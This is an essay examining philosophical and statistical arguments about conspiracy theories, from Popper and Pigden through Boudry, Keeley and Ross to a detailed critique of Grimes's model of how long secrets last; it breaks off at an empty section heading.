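The philosophical debate goes back to Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that to explain a social event is to find the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Fifty years later Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?*, took the attack apart. On his reading, Popper's argument is:

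1. If the conspiracy theory of society is true, social events happen because somebody successfully plotted to bring them about.
2. Plots seldom achieve what the plotters wanted.
3. So the conspiracy theory of society is false.

Pigden accepts the conclusion but objects that hardly anyone has ever held the view it refutes. Politicians who see plots everywhere spend their time trying to foil them, so they must believe that plots can fail. The conclusion also does not count against any particular accusation, just as the fact that not every fire is arson does not show that a particular warehouse burned down by accident.

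Popper may have been criticising a way of doing social science that looks only for people's intentions and ignores results nobody intended, rather than particular accusations. If so, people who use his phrase to dismiss an accusation are mistaken. Pigden's example is Sir Robert Armstrong, the British cabinet secretary, who gave evidence in an Australian court during the government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher*. A lawyer suggested that the government had let a friendly writer publish an embarrassing spy story so that the story would come from someone sympathetic. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and untrue. Pigden thinks there probably was such an arrangement.

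Popper's point about failure might still support a weaker conclusion, that any given event is probably not the work of plotters. Pigden replies that even a failed plot can explain a great deal. The Communist hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 wanted to save the Soviet Union but hastened its end. Pigden adds that a plan can fail in the long run after many of its steps have worked, and that some plots succeed. In 1688, English nobles secretly invited William of Orange to invade, James II's officers deserted by prior arrangement, and William became king.

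Popper's argument gives little reason to doubt explanations that involve conspiracies, at least small ones. When George II came to the throne in 1727, he put off naming a chief minister, and rival factions in Parliament bid for his favour by voting him a larger income. Queen Caroline may have planned the delay, she may have seen the advantage of a delay already under way, or the king may just have been slow and lucky. Pigden argues that nothing in Popper justifies treating the first explanation as less likely before examining the evidence. That seems right because the plan needed only a few people to keep quiet for a fortnight, though it would be much less obvious for a plan that needed two thousand.

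### The case for particularism

Pigden, David Coady and M Dentith are among the best-known particularists. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. History is full of conspiracies, including most coups and many assassinations.
2. So the fact that a theory alleges a conspiracy is not a good reason to reject it.
3. Conspiracy theories have no other defect in common.
4. So people should judge each one on its own evidence.

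In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) defends a moderate generalism, but he accepts that on a neutral definition nobody sensible would reject every conspiracy theory. He disputes the claim that these theories have no defect in common.

The argument is also weaker than it looks, because the number of conspiracies is a poor guide to the share of conspiracy theories that are true. Suppose a country has ten real plots in a year and its people make a thousand accusations. Even if one accusation correctly describes each plot, 99 per cent of the accusations are false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith thinks we usually set the prior for a conspiracy too low because we underestimate how often conspiracies have occurred. That may be right, but a randomly chosen accusation could still be very unlikely to be true.

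Particularists sometimes reply that individuals of any kind, including theories, should be judged on their merits and not by the statistics of a group. This is a good principle for people, but a theory has no right to a fair hearing, and considering its base rate is no more unfair than a doctor considering how rare a disease is. If fairness matters here, it matters most for the people a theory accuses. Stokes, in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, rejects strict generalism but argues that the moral harm of making such accusations is a reason for restraint.

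A person can follow the particularists' advice to judge each claim on its evidence and still start with the generalists' suspicion, because Bayes's rule combines the evidence with a prior probability. The two sides still disagree about how low that prior should be, and whether the typical conspiracy theory has some other fault that lowers it further.

### Boudry on missing traces

Boudry thinks he has found such a fault. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an event usually leaves many separate traces, any few of which would be enough to show that it happened. For example, a burglar who wipes away his fingerprints may still leave footprints. A conspiracy involves several people over a period of time, so it should leave more traces than a burglary, and a big conspiracy should leave more than a small one.

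His main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations, but American agencies had picked up so many signs of them that the director of the CIA could tell the president that evening who was responsible. Under the rival theory, the US government destroyed the twin towers with explosives. Preparing a large building for demolition takes weeks or months, so the plot would have required dozens or hundreds of people. Thousands of motivated amateurs have looked for a document or a confession from any of them and found nothing.

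Boudry adds that the longer an honest search finds no evidence of a conspiracy, the more that absence counts against the theory. Believers can reply that the investigators were in on the plot, but a bigger plot should have left more traces. Explaining why nobody found those requires a bigger plot still. Boudry's rule of thumb is to give up a conspiracy theory once it could be true only if the plotters were "preternaturally intelligent and powerful".

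A small calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose that the probability of a plot is 10 per cent. If there is one, suppose that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the plotters control every inquiry, and that otherwise each inquiry has a 90 per cent chance of finding proof. Two inquiries find nothing. If there is no plot, this was certain to happen. If there is one, its probability was

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.06

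The odds on a plot therefore fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 150, a probability of less than 1 per cent. The version in which the plotters control everything made up only 5 per cent of the probability of a plot before the inquiries, but makes up 84 per cent after them. The theory has grown, as Boudry describes, without anyone reasoning badly. It would still be a mistake to think the larger version had become likely, because its own probability has risen only from 0.50 per cent to 0.55 per cent. Missing evidence can therefore support a theory of a huge cover-up, as believers say, but in this example it adds very little support.

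The weak point in Boudry's argument is its assumption that investigators who find no plot must be either right or corrupt. Honest investigators can also fail because someone has withheld information from them. Boudry says that to explain why the Warren Commission blamed Oswald alone, believers in a plot must suppose that the commission took part in a cover-up or at least chose to ignore it. But it took only a few CIA officers to keep the agency's knowledge of Oswald from the commission, so a failed inquiry need not imply the ever larger plots that Boudry describes.

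Traces can also exist without anyone recognising them. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study for 36 years before the scandal broke, and the published seeds of the NIST curves contained the evidence of their innocent origin from the start. Boudry accepts that small plots leave fewer traces, that traces fade, and that missing evidence means less in a dictatorship, where the powerful can silence witnesses. His argument is therefore strong against plots that would need many people in an open society, but weak against a secret among six officials. He believes almost all popular conspiracy theories break his rule, but he has not counted them. COINTELPRO was, in outline, an unofficial theory before 1971, and it needed no superhuman plotters.

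### Napolitano on beliefs closed to evidence

If somebody is running a cover-up, some of the evidence will be misleading. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* describes how treating contrary evidence as fake looks like cheating, even though a believer in a powerful conspiracy should expect fake evidence.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, argues that believing in a conspiracy can excuse dismissing some of the contrary evidence but never all of it. She calls such a belief self-insulated if the believer would use the conspiracy to explain away any counterevidence, and she proposes reserving the term "conspiracy theory" for self-insulated beliefs. She argues that conspiracy theories, so defined, are always irrational. For example, when *The Times* exposed *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* in 1921 as a forged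 plan for Jewish world domination, many of its admirers dismissed the exposure as part of the plot.

Her conclusion is hard to deny, but it concerns believers, not their beliefs. On her definition, the same accusation is a conspiracy theory when Joan makes it against the mayor for the twentieth time, but not when a neighbour makes it after noticing a paid-off mortgage. Joan's stubbornness is a good reason to ignore her opinion, but it isn't evidence about whether the mayor took the bribe, because she would have accused him anyway. *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, a direct reply to Napolitano, argues that her definition fails her own standards of matching ordinary language and being useful in research.

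It is also unclear how many people fit the description. In December 2016 Edgar Welch took a rifle into Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington, to rescue children from a nonexistent trafficking ring. He had believed Pizzagate, a false theory about Hillary Clinton and her circle. Finding no captive children changed his mind at least a little. He gave himself up and told a reporter that his intelligence "wasn't 100 percent", while other believers decided that he was an actor. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI chatbot, which answered people's own reasons for believing in a conspiracy, lowered their belief by about a fifth on average.

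Scientists, too, protect their theories from contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it was not there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Steve Clarke uses this kind of contrast to separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones. The theory behind the Watergate reporting led journalists to correct predictions about what the people involved would do. The theory that Elvis Presley faked his funeral led to no such discoveries, and its defenders only revised it to protect it from contrary evidence. Pigden objects that Clarke never showed that most conspiracy theories are like the one about Elvis. Clarke's test is still useful for judging a single theory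 when its predictions are known.

### A recipe that works for any event

Boudry also explains how to make a conspiracy theory about anything. The theorist treats the official account as a cover story, looks for gaps in it, which every account has, and names whoever benefited as the plotters, since someone always benefits. The theorist can then claim that the plotters destroyed any missing evidence, forged any contrary evidence and paid anyone who objects. This method works even when the official account already describes a conspiracy. For example, some people believe that Richard Nixon's enemies staged the Watergate break-in to bring him down.

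People can always construct a conspiracy theory about a major event, so they will produce such theories whether or not anyone plotted it. The theories are about as likely to exist without a conspiracy as with one, which in Bayesian terms means a likelihood ratio close to 1. Boudry concludes that a popular unofficial theory about a recent event is very probably unfounded.

The recipe shows that rumours are poor evidence for a conspiracy, but it does not make them evidence against one, so the conclusion needs further support. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were before anyone proposed the theory. The theory is still improbable if conspiracies are rare among events of that kind, but it was never improbable if they are common, as they are among coups.

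Boudry's observation that the recipe produces rival theories is a stronger objection. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that Oswald had not acted alone. Asked who was behind Kennedy's murder, 13 per cent of those polled chose the Mafia and another 13 per cent the federal government, 7 per cent the CIA, 5 per cent Cuba, and 3 per cent each Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. Some of these groups could have worked together, but most of the theories must be wrong even if there was a plot. Someone who thinks a second gunman is quite likely should still doubt any particular theory about who sent him.

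Boudry goes too far when he says that rival theories can all explain the evidence equally well. Two theories can both fit the facts while one needs far more unlikely assumptions than the other. Nor does every accusation start from who benefited. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers warned about Dual_EC_DRBG by showing exactly how a back door could work, which they could not have done for most random number generators.

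### Levy on deferring to experts

Most people cannot judge the engineering of a skyscraper or the genetics of a virus, and in 2007 the philosopher Neil Levy argued that they should therefore trust the people who can. He treated conspiracy theories as explanations that conflict with the relevant experts' account. In his view, the experts who deserve trust belong to properly constituted bodies, in which many trained people examine the question, publish their methods and have something to gain by catching each other's mistakes. An amateur who disagrees with such a body is much more likely to be wrong than the body is. Levy added that people who reject the experts also lose contact with those best able to correct them.

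One objection is that relying on expert rejection begs the question when the theory accuses the experts themselves. Boudry, himself a generalist, raises this objection but concedes that expert rejection is still a good guide for lay people. Another objection is that authorities spread false conspiracy theories of their own. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) criticises generalists for concentrating on outsiders and neglecting theories from dominant institutions. Coady's favourite example is the American government's claim, before it invaded Iraq in 2003, that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction.

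Iraq is not a fair test of Levy's principle, though, because the intelligence agencies were not the kind of body he had in mind. They kept most of their evidence secret, so outsiders could not check it. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG even supports the principle, because anyone who trusted the open community of cryptographers over the agency that approved the generator would have become suspicious in 2007.

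Levy's principle fits other cases less well. Almost no reader of the Tuskegee papers protested, and in early 2020 scientists dismissed a laboratory origin for COVID-19 more firmly than the evidence allowed. In both cases, other experts either did not ask the right question or were reluctant to ask it. The principle is therefore more reliable when specialists outside the accused group have examined the accusation than when they have merely said nothing about it.

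The argument about experts also gives the two camps a disagreement that isn't only about words. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that the existing dispute is merely verbal, because each side is right about what it means by "conspiracy theory", and then revive a more substantive version. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, would drop the labels. Hill (2024), in *Where Are the Generalists?*, is sympathetic to that proposal, partly because almost nobody openly defends the view that particularists attack. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, want to keep the labels. Particularists have a fair point that people can rely on generalism without defending it in a journal, as Armstrong did in court.

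### Who exposes real conspiracies?

Coady argues that conspiracy theorists serve democracy by watching for plots. Lewandowsky, Lloyd and Brophy (2018), in *When THUNCing Trumps Thinking*, reply that conspiracy theorists have no record of finding any. They list five real conspiracies and say that conspiracy theorists were not the first to suggest or reveal any of them. A Lebanese newspaper broke the story of Iran-Contra, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Insiders revealed the other four: false reports of an attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the Tuskegee study, PRISM, and misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory. The Open University goes further and says that conspiracy theorists have never exposed a scandal.

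Particularists answer that the reporters and investigators were themselves conspiracy theorists, in the neutral sense. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein suspected a secret plan in Nixon's circle and went looking for evidence of it. The particularists are right about this, but it does not refute Lewandowsky and colleagues, who are talking about a style of thinking. Lewandowsky and colleagues' own claim risks being true by definition. If anyone who finds a real plot by careful work counts as a conventional thinker, then conspiracy theorists can never find one. Lewandowsky and colleagues see this risk and say that researchers must identify the conspiracist style independently. Their list does not do that, because it records who had the information. Whistleblowers had it through their jobs, and an outsider could not have leaked the PRISM slides, however good their judgement.

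The burglary at the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, is a harder case for them. William Davidon, the physicist who organised it, already believed that the bureau was spying on the anti-war movement and wanted documents to prove it. His suspicion led directly to the proof. But he also fits The Open University's description of how serious investigators think, because he treated the plot as a hypothesis he could test. Asking whether someone treats a conspiracy as a hypothesis or a fixed principle is more useful than asking whether they are a conspiracy theorist. *Trust No One?* makes the related point against Coady that people who believe false conspiracy theories do not therefore support the strong independent institutions that expose real ones.

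### Testing the warning signs

In 2020 Lewandowsky and the psychologist John Cook published *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, which gives the public seven signs of conspiratorial thinking. The table shows how they apply to cases whose outcome is at least partly known.

| Sign | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Nefarious intent | Nearly every accusation of conspiracy has it, true or false |
| Persecuted victim | It fits the activists of the 1960s, whom the FBI really was persecuting |
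| Overriding suspicion | It depends on how much suspicion is too much, which people judge differently |
| Something must be wrong | It fits critics of the Warren Commission who kept changing their theories but were right that it lacked important information |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Unexplained numbers led to a true suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG and a false one about the NIST curves |
| Immune to evidence | It is a serious fault, but it shows only once there is strong contrary evidence to ignore |
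| Contradictory | Two incompatible theories cannot both be true, but one of them might be |

Most of these signs describe the person making the accusation, so they may help a reader decide whose opinion to trust. Nobody has taken accusations recorded before their outcome was known and measured whether the signs are more common among the false ones than the true ones. Lewandowsky and colleagues based an earlier version of the list on bloggers' responses to research about climate-change denial, and those responses contained no true conspiracy theories for comparison.

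The earlier version included a more useful sign, "thinking in unreflective counterfactuals", which means making a claim without considering what else would have to be true. In March 2017, for example, Donald Trump said that Barack Obama had tapped the phones in Trump Tower. If Obama's officials had a warrant, a judge must have found good grounds for it. If they did not, an agency must have broken the law in complete secrecy, and somebody must then have told Trump without leaving any evidence. Lewandowsky and colleagues also discuss Trump's claim that Hillary Clinton won the popular vote in 2016 because of at least three million illegal votes. Trump seemed to have Hispanic immigrants in mind, but about a third of legal Hispanic voters had supported him. If the illegal voters had split the same way, Clinton's lead would have required about nine million of them.

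We can ask what else would have to be true if a claim were true, no matter who makes it, and the answer bears directly on the claim's probability. Noordhof (2025) defends a general view of this kind in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*. He identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, but he doesn't condemn theories that lack them.

### Bridgegate and Pizzagate

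True and false theories may also differ in how their stories are structured. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) compares one true theory with one false one by computer.

Bridgegate was a real conspiracy. In September 2013, aides to New Jersey governor Chris Christie and their allies at the authority that runs the George Washington Bridge closed lanes leading to it from Fort Lee to punish the town's mayor, who had refused to endorse Christie. They told the public it was a traffic study. The Supreme Court overturned two convictions in 2020 because the scheme had not aimed at money or property, but it did not doubt that the scheme was real. Pizzagate was a false theory that began when people read a secret code into the stolen emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign,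 after WikiLeaks published them.

For Bridgegate the researchers used 385 news reports, and for Pizzagate 17,498 posts from forums where believers gathered. Their software broke sentences into pairs of actors (people, places or things) and the relationship between them, such as "Podesta" and "Clinton's campaign" joined by "chaired". It then grouped the different names for each actor, drew a network of all the relationships, and looked for clusters of actors with many links to each other. As a check, the researchers compared the networks with diagrams from *The New York Times*. The software found every actor in the diagrams and about five-sixths of the relationships that experts had labelled.

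The Pizzagate network joined four subjects that otherwise had little to do with each other: Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, a restaurant, and child trafficking with Satanism. Believers connected them through their readings of the WikiLeaks emails, and when Tangherlini and colleagues removed those links, the network fell into separate pieces. The Bridgegate network stayed in one piece even without Bridget Kelly, one of the main plotters, because New Jersey's politicians and officials had many other dealings with each other.

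The Pizzagate and Bridgegate stories also grew at different speeds. All the actors in Pizzagate appeared within about a month. Tangherlini and colleagues say that those in Bridgegate took nearly six years to emerge, as investigations and trials brought in new names, although that period extends past the February 2018 cut-off they give for the articles they studied. They suggest that false theories may settle quickly while true ones keep growing, and that analysts might use such differences to tell them apart.

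They admit that two cases cannot establish this, and their choice of cases weakens the comparison further. They picked a false theory that had already stopped growing and a real plot that was already in the courts. One set of texts came from anonymous forum users and the other from professional reporters with editors, so some of the differences may be between forums and newspapers.

Real conspiracies can also link unrelated subjects through only a few connections. Iran-Contra involved arms deals with Iran, hostages in Lebanon and a war in Nicaragua, and Oliver North, a White House aide, was one of the few people who linked them. An early account of it might have looked more like Pizzagate than Bridgegate.

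Another problem with using the difference in growth is that much of the growth may come after a plot has been proved. The emails that proved the Bridgegate plot became public in January 2014, less than five months after Kelly had written that it was "time for some traffic problems in Fort Lee". Most of the new names came later, from the inquiries and trials that the emails prompted. In November 2013 there was only a local suspicion involving few people, and a reader could have learned very little from its network about whether it was true.

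## Would someone have talked? Arguments and models of how long secrets last

Bridget Kelly's emails exposed the Bridgegate plot within five months. People who reject a conspiracy theory often assume that real plots are exposed like this, and that someone would have talked if the theory were true. Douglas and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they write that conspiracies "tend to fail". They cite four sources, including an article by the philosopher Brian Keeley and a mathematical model by the physicist David Robert Grimes, both of which critics have examined in detail.

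### Keeley on the cost of distrust

The main example in Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) is the April 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Courts convicted Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols. According to a popular rival theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms were watching the bombers and planned to arrest them at the last moment, to repair the bureau's reputation after its disastrous raid at Waco. In this theory, the agents lost track of the bombers and then hid their own involvement.

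Keeley does not find this absurd or object that the theory is impossible to refute. Physicists can demand refutable theories because neutrinos, unlike conspirators, do not try to avoid detection. Anyone who had required the accusations against Richard Nixon to be refutable might have dropped them too early.

Keeley objects that believers have to accuse more and more people of lying as time passes. At first, only a few agents and their superiors need to be lying. Then the FBI investigates and reports no such plot, so the believer concludes that the FBI is lying too. When reporters also find nothing, the believer decides that they are hiding something as well. Each accusation discredits a source that the believer needs for other beliefs. Hardly anyone has personally checked that gold is an element or that the platypus is a mammal. We believe such things because we trust the people who checked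 and the institutions that check their work. Holocaust denial is Keeley's extreme case, since anyone who could fake that much evidence could fake the evidence for the whole Second World War. He draws no exact line, but thinks we should give up a theory when it demands "more skepticism than we can stomach".

Like Boudry's argument about missing traces, this one overlooks honest investigators who have been deceived. But it suggests a useful way to compare theories by how many other beliefs a person would have to give up to accept each one. Believing that two agents burned a file before the FBI arrived requires distrusting only those two agents, while believing that the FBI, the courts and every newspaper knew leaves a person with little to rely on. One of the six conspiracy theories that open Keeley's article is that the National Security Agency records all transatlantic communications. Snowden's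 documents later showed interception on an enormous scale, though not that the agency recorded everything. Suspecting this in 1999 required distrusting only an agency whose job is secret interception.

Keeley also makes the simpler argument that bureaucracies leak. He finds it implausible that nobody at the bureau in Oklahoma would have told the press, or at least a lover or a relative. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that outsiders don't know how many secrets people tell their lovers. Such confessions usually go no further, so the rest of us would not hear of them.

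### Three versions of the argument

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) identifies three versions of the "argument from loose lips", the argument that someone would have talked if the plot were real. All three target alleged plots that involve many people and that no reputable news source has confirmed.

The epistemic version, which Ross attributes to Keeley, is about justification. A large plot could come out in many ways, such as through a careless member, a guilty conscience, a plea bargain or a reporter. Anyone who knows this has an initial reason not to believe that a large group is keeping such a secret, though other evidence could outweigh it. The alethic version (from the Greek for "truth") makes the stronger claim that any big conspiracy would have come out by now, so every theory that alleges an unexposed one is false. Grimes's statistical version estimates the probability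 of exposure after a given time.

The alethic version is too strong. In 1960 it would have ruled out the Tuskegee study, MKUltra and COINTELPRO, which were all under way at the time, at least if they count as big. Ross adds that neither the epistemic nor the alethic version works against a new theory, because a plot that could be exposed in many ways might still stay secret for years. The statistical version can deal with new theories because its formula includes time.

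None of the three addresses the evidence that believers put forward. Ross gives the example of a lottery ticket holder who sees her winning numbers on television and checks them. She should not conclude that she has lost because winning was so improbable. Continued silence is likewise one piece of evidence to weigh with the others. How much it should count depends on numbers, which Grimes tried to supply.

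### Grimes's formula

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, starts with *p*, the probability that any one conspirator gives the secret away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Each conspirator keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *N* of them and they act independently, they all keep quiet with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one leak in the year is therefore

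*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes then treats *φ* as the average number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks happen at random at a steady rate. For events like that, the probability of none in *t* years is exp(−*tφ*), where exp is the exponential function. The probability that the secret has come out by then is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*tφ*)

Suppose ten people share a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. Then *φ* is about 0.096, and after five years *L* is about 38 per cent. If a single leak is always enough to prove the plot, as Grimes assumes, *L* equals *F*, the probability that a true conspiracy would have come to light by now. The likelihood ratio for continued silence is then 1 − *L*.

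To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that came out: PRISM, the Tuskegee study and a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the laboratory's unscientific methods. They ignored him, and he eventually went public. A later official review found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony, and by then some of the defendants had been executed or had died in prison.

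Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, it had at least an even chance of having done so. Setting *L* to one half and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / *t*)^(1/*N*)

| Case | People counted | Years | *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lowest value means that about one person in 244,000 leaks in a year. Grimes used it throughout to give the conspiracy theories he tested the best chance. For a faked moon landing he counted NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 in 1965, which makes *φ* about 0.814. *L* reaches 95 per cent when *tφ* equals ln 20, or about 2.996, which takes 2.996 / 0.814 = 3.68 years.

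He got similar times for other theories if enough people knew the secret. A hidden cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure if all 714,000 employees of eight drug companies knew. A cover-up of harm from vaccines would take 3.15 years if the drug companies took part, but nearly 35 if only the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control did.

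### How fragile the numbers are

The highest value of *p* is 60 times the lowest. How much this difference changes the results depends on the size of the plot and on what chance of exposure counts as failure.

| People who know | Years to a 5% chance of exposure, lowest *p* | Years to 95%, lowest *p* | Years to 95%, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 7,327 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 734 | 14 |
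| 10,000 | 1.3 | 75 | 3.3 |
| 411,000 | 0.06 | 3.68 | 3.0 |

In his abstract, Grimes writes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". Yet by the standard he applied to the moon landing, a plot of 1,000 could take 734 years to fail. The results differ because he changed the threshold. For the claim in the abstract, he calculated how large a plot can be while keeping its chance of exposure below 5 per cent, which for ten years is 1,257 people. He therefore calls a plot of 1,000 untenable even though, at the same *p*, it has a 96 per cent chance of lasting its first decade and a better than even chance of lasting 169 years. As Hagen notes, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the claim that plots of this size are unlikely to succeed.

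How much ten years of silence should count against an alleged plot of 1,000 people depends heavily on *p*. At the lowest *p* the likelihood ratio is 0.96, so the silence barely lowers the odds that the theory is true, while at the highest *p* the ratio is 0.11, which cuts those odds to about a ninth. We can't tell from Grimes's three cases which ratio is closer to the truth.

The formula also implies that *L* cannot reach 95 per cent in less than 2.996 years, because *φ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. By this formula, even a plot that everyone on Earth knew about would probably stay secret for several months. The formula wrongly treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks in a year. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare, but among 411,000 people the average would be 1.68 a year, about twice the figure that Grimes used.

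This error makes large plots look less likely to be exposed than they should, so correcting it would not help the theory of a faked moon landing. But the error also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the model to claims about the pandemic, using a weekly leak rate. He calculated that if 2.1 million telephone company employees were hiding a link between 5G masts and the disease, the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in 20 weeks. The yearly formula gives three years for the same number of people and almost the same leak rate.

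The assumption of an even chance is a bigger problem. Grimes describes his values of *p* as lower bounds, but a secret can come out early through bad luck. If PRISM had only a 5 per cent chance of coming out within six years, and Snowden's leak was that unlikely event, *p* would be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. That is roughly a fourteenth of Grimes's lowest value, and the faked moon landing would need 27 years instead of 3.68. Since 27 years is less than half the time since the first landing, his conclusion about a plot of 411,000 people still holds, but conclusions about plots of a few thousand people have less room for error.

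The dates are also open to argument. Grimes started the FBI case in 1992, when Whitehurst's letters began. He notes that starting in 1932, when the laboratory opened, would lower *p* more than tenfold, but rejects this because nobody could have known about the problems for most of that time. He counted only 25 years for Tuskegee because he thought the study became unethical when doctors withheld penicillin in the 1940s. Hagen rightly objects that the doctors were deceiving the men from 1932, and that how long people can keep a secret does not depend on when it became wrong to keep it. With the full 40 years, Tuskegee gives a *p* of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the time for the moon landing rises to about 4.6 years.

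However, Hagen goes too far in treating those 40 years as simple proof that the analysis is invalid, because Grimes's formula gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret that long. Tuskegee contradicts the sweeping claim in the paper's abstract, but it is consistent with the model.

### Secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that somebody exposed. If, for every programme like PRISM, nine others of the same size have stayed secret for six years, there would have been one exposure for every 60 years of secrecy instead of one every six years. The true *p* would then be roughly a tenth of the estimate.

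Grimes accepts that his sample might be biased in this way, but answers that his other choices were so cautious that *p* is probably higher for most conspiracies. He adds that even small ones such as Watergate came out fast, but Watergate is another exposed case, so using it as evidence introduces the same bias. Ross thinks a larger collection of exposed plots would not help either, because other plots may stay hidden precisely because their organisers choose members more carefully or punish them more harshly. He considers *p* impossible to estimate for now. Grimes's three cases are certainly too few to correct for the bias, but economists have enough cases of some kinds of wrongdoing, such as price-fixing, to attempt a correction, so Ross may be too pessimistic about those.

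Ross also doubts that leaks are independent. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, and conspirators can threaten each other. Differences between plots also matter, because the riskiest ones tend to be exposed first, which lowers the average risk among those still secret. Suppose that half of all plots have a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year and the other half have 1 per cent. A plot that ran the average risk of 10.5 per cent every year would be almost certain to come out within 50 years. But only about 70 per cent of the mixed group would come out, because nearly all the plots that survived the early years would be low-risk ones. A model with one constant *p* therefore exaggerates how much a long silence counts against an old theory.

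### Who knew, and who told

For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though he says far fewer people probably knew about the programme. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service. He describes these counts as generous to conspirators, because *p* is smaller when one exposure is divided among more people.

That is true of the estimate of *p*, but Grimes counted whole workforces again when he applied it. If one employee in a hundred knew the secret at both the NSA and NASA, the two exaggerations cancel out, and a faked moon landing would still reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 3.68 years. If the proportions differ, the answer can be very wrong. Hagen suggests that a faked landing might have needed only a few hundred people to know the truth. With 300 conspirators and Grimes's lowest *p*, reaching a 95 per cent chance of exposure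 would take about 2,400 years. If only 300 people had known about PRISM as well, it would take 26 years.

Grimes argues that a scientific fraud could last only if nearly the whole field joined in, because scientists check each other's results and a few cheats could not fool everyone else for long. This argument works well where outsiders can repeat the measurements, as they can with atmospheric temperature, but badly for private information. Hagen asks why, if a few scientists at one drug company found a cure for cancer and their managers buried it, anyone at seven rival companies would have to know. Grimes's total of 714,000 people assumes that everyone at those companies would know.

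Soviet tracking of the moon flight may be a better argument against a hoax than the number of NASA employees. Hagen cites the sociologist Ted Goertzel's observation that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight. They were outside the alleged plot, and their government would have been delighted to expose it. A few hundred people with the right instruments and a strong motive can be more likely to expose a hoax than 400,000 employees who know only their own part of the work.

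The three cases also fit the model poorly because none of the people who exposed the secrets was a conspirator, as Dentith points out in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*. Snowden and Peter Buxtun came across the secrets at work, and Whitehurst was checking other people's results. Grimes set out to measure how often conspirators give themselves away, and he explicitly excluded exposure by outsiders. Hagen partly defends Grimes because all three worked in or for the organisations concerned, and such people are more likely than strangers to notice wrongdoing. If so, *p* measures how often an employee discovers a secret and manages to expose it. That depends on how many people are in a position to stumble on the secret, which we can't work out from the size of the plot or the workforce.

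One leak is not always enough, either. Whitehurst wrote letters for years. Hagen lists several people who spoke about NSA surveillance before Snowden. One was Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the agency access to huge amounts of data. His claim reached the press and Congress, but little changed. Snowden succeeded where the others had failed because he had documents.

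People have talked about Kennedy's murder, too. E. Howard Hunt, a CIA officer convicted over Watergate, claimed on his deathbed to have been a "bench warmer" in a plot to kill the president. Hagen does not offer Hunt's claim as proof, and a deathbed story without documents is weak evidence. But since Hunt did talk, "someone would have talked" is the wrong test for this theory. A better test is whether anyone who knew would by now have produced evidence that outsiders could check. Far fewer conspirators could do that than could tell a story, so the lack of such evidence should count less against the theory than Grimes's formula implies.

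### A mistake about dead conspirators

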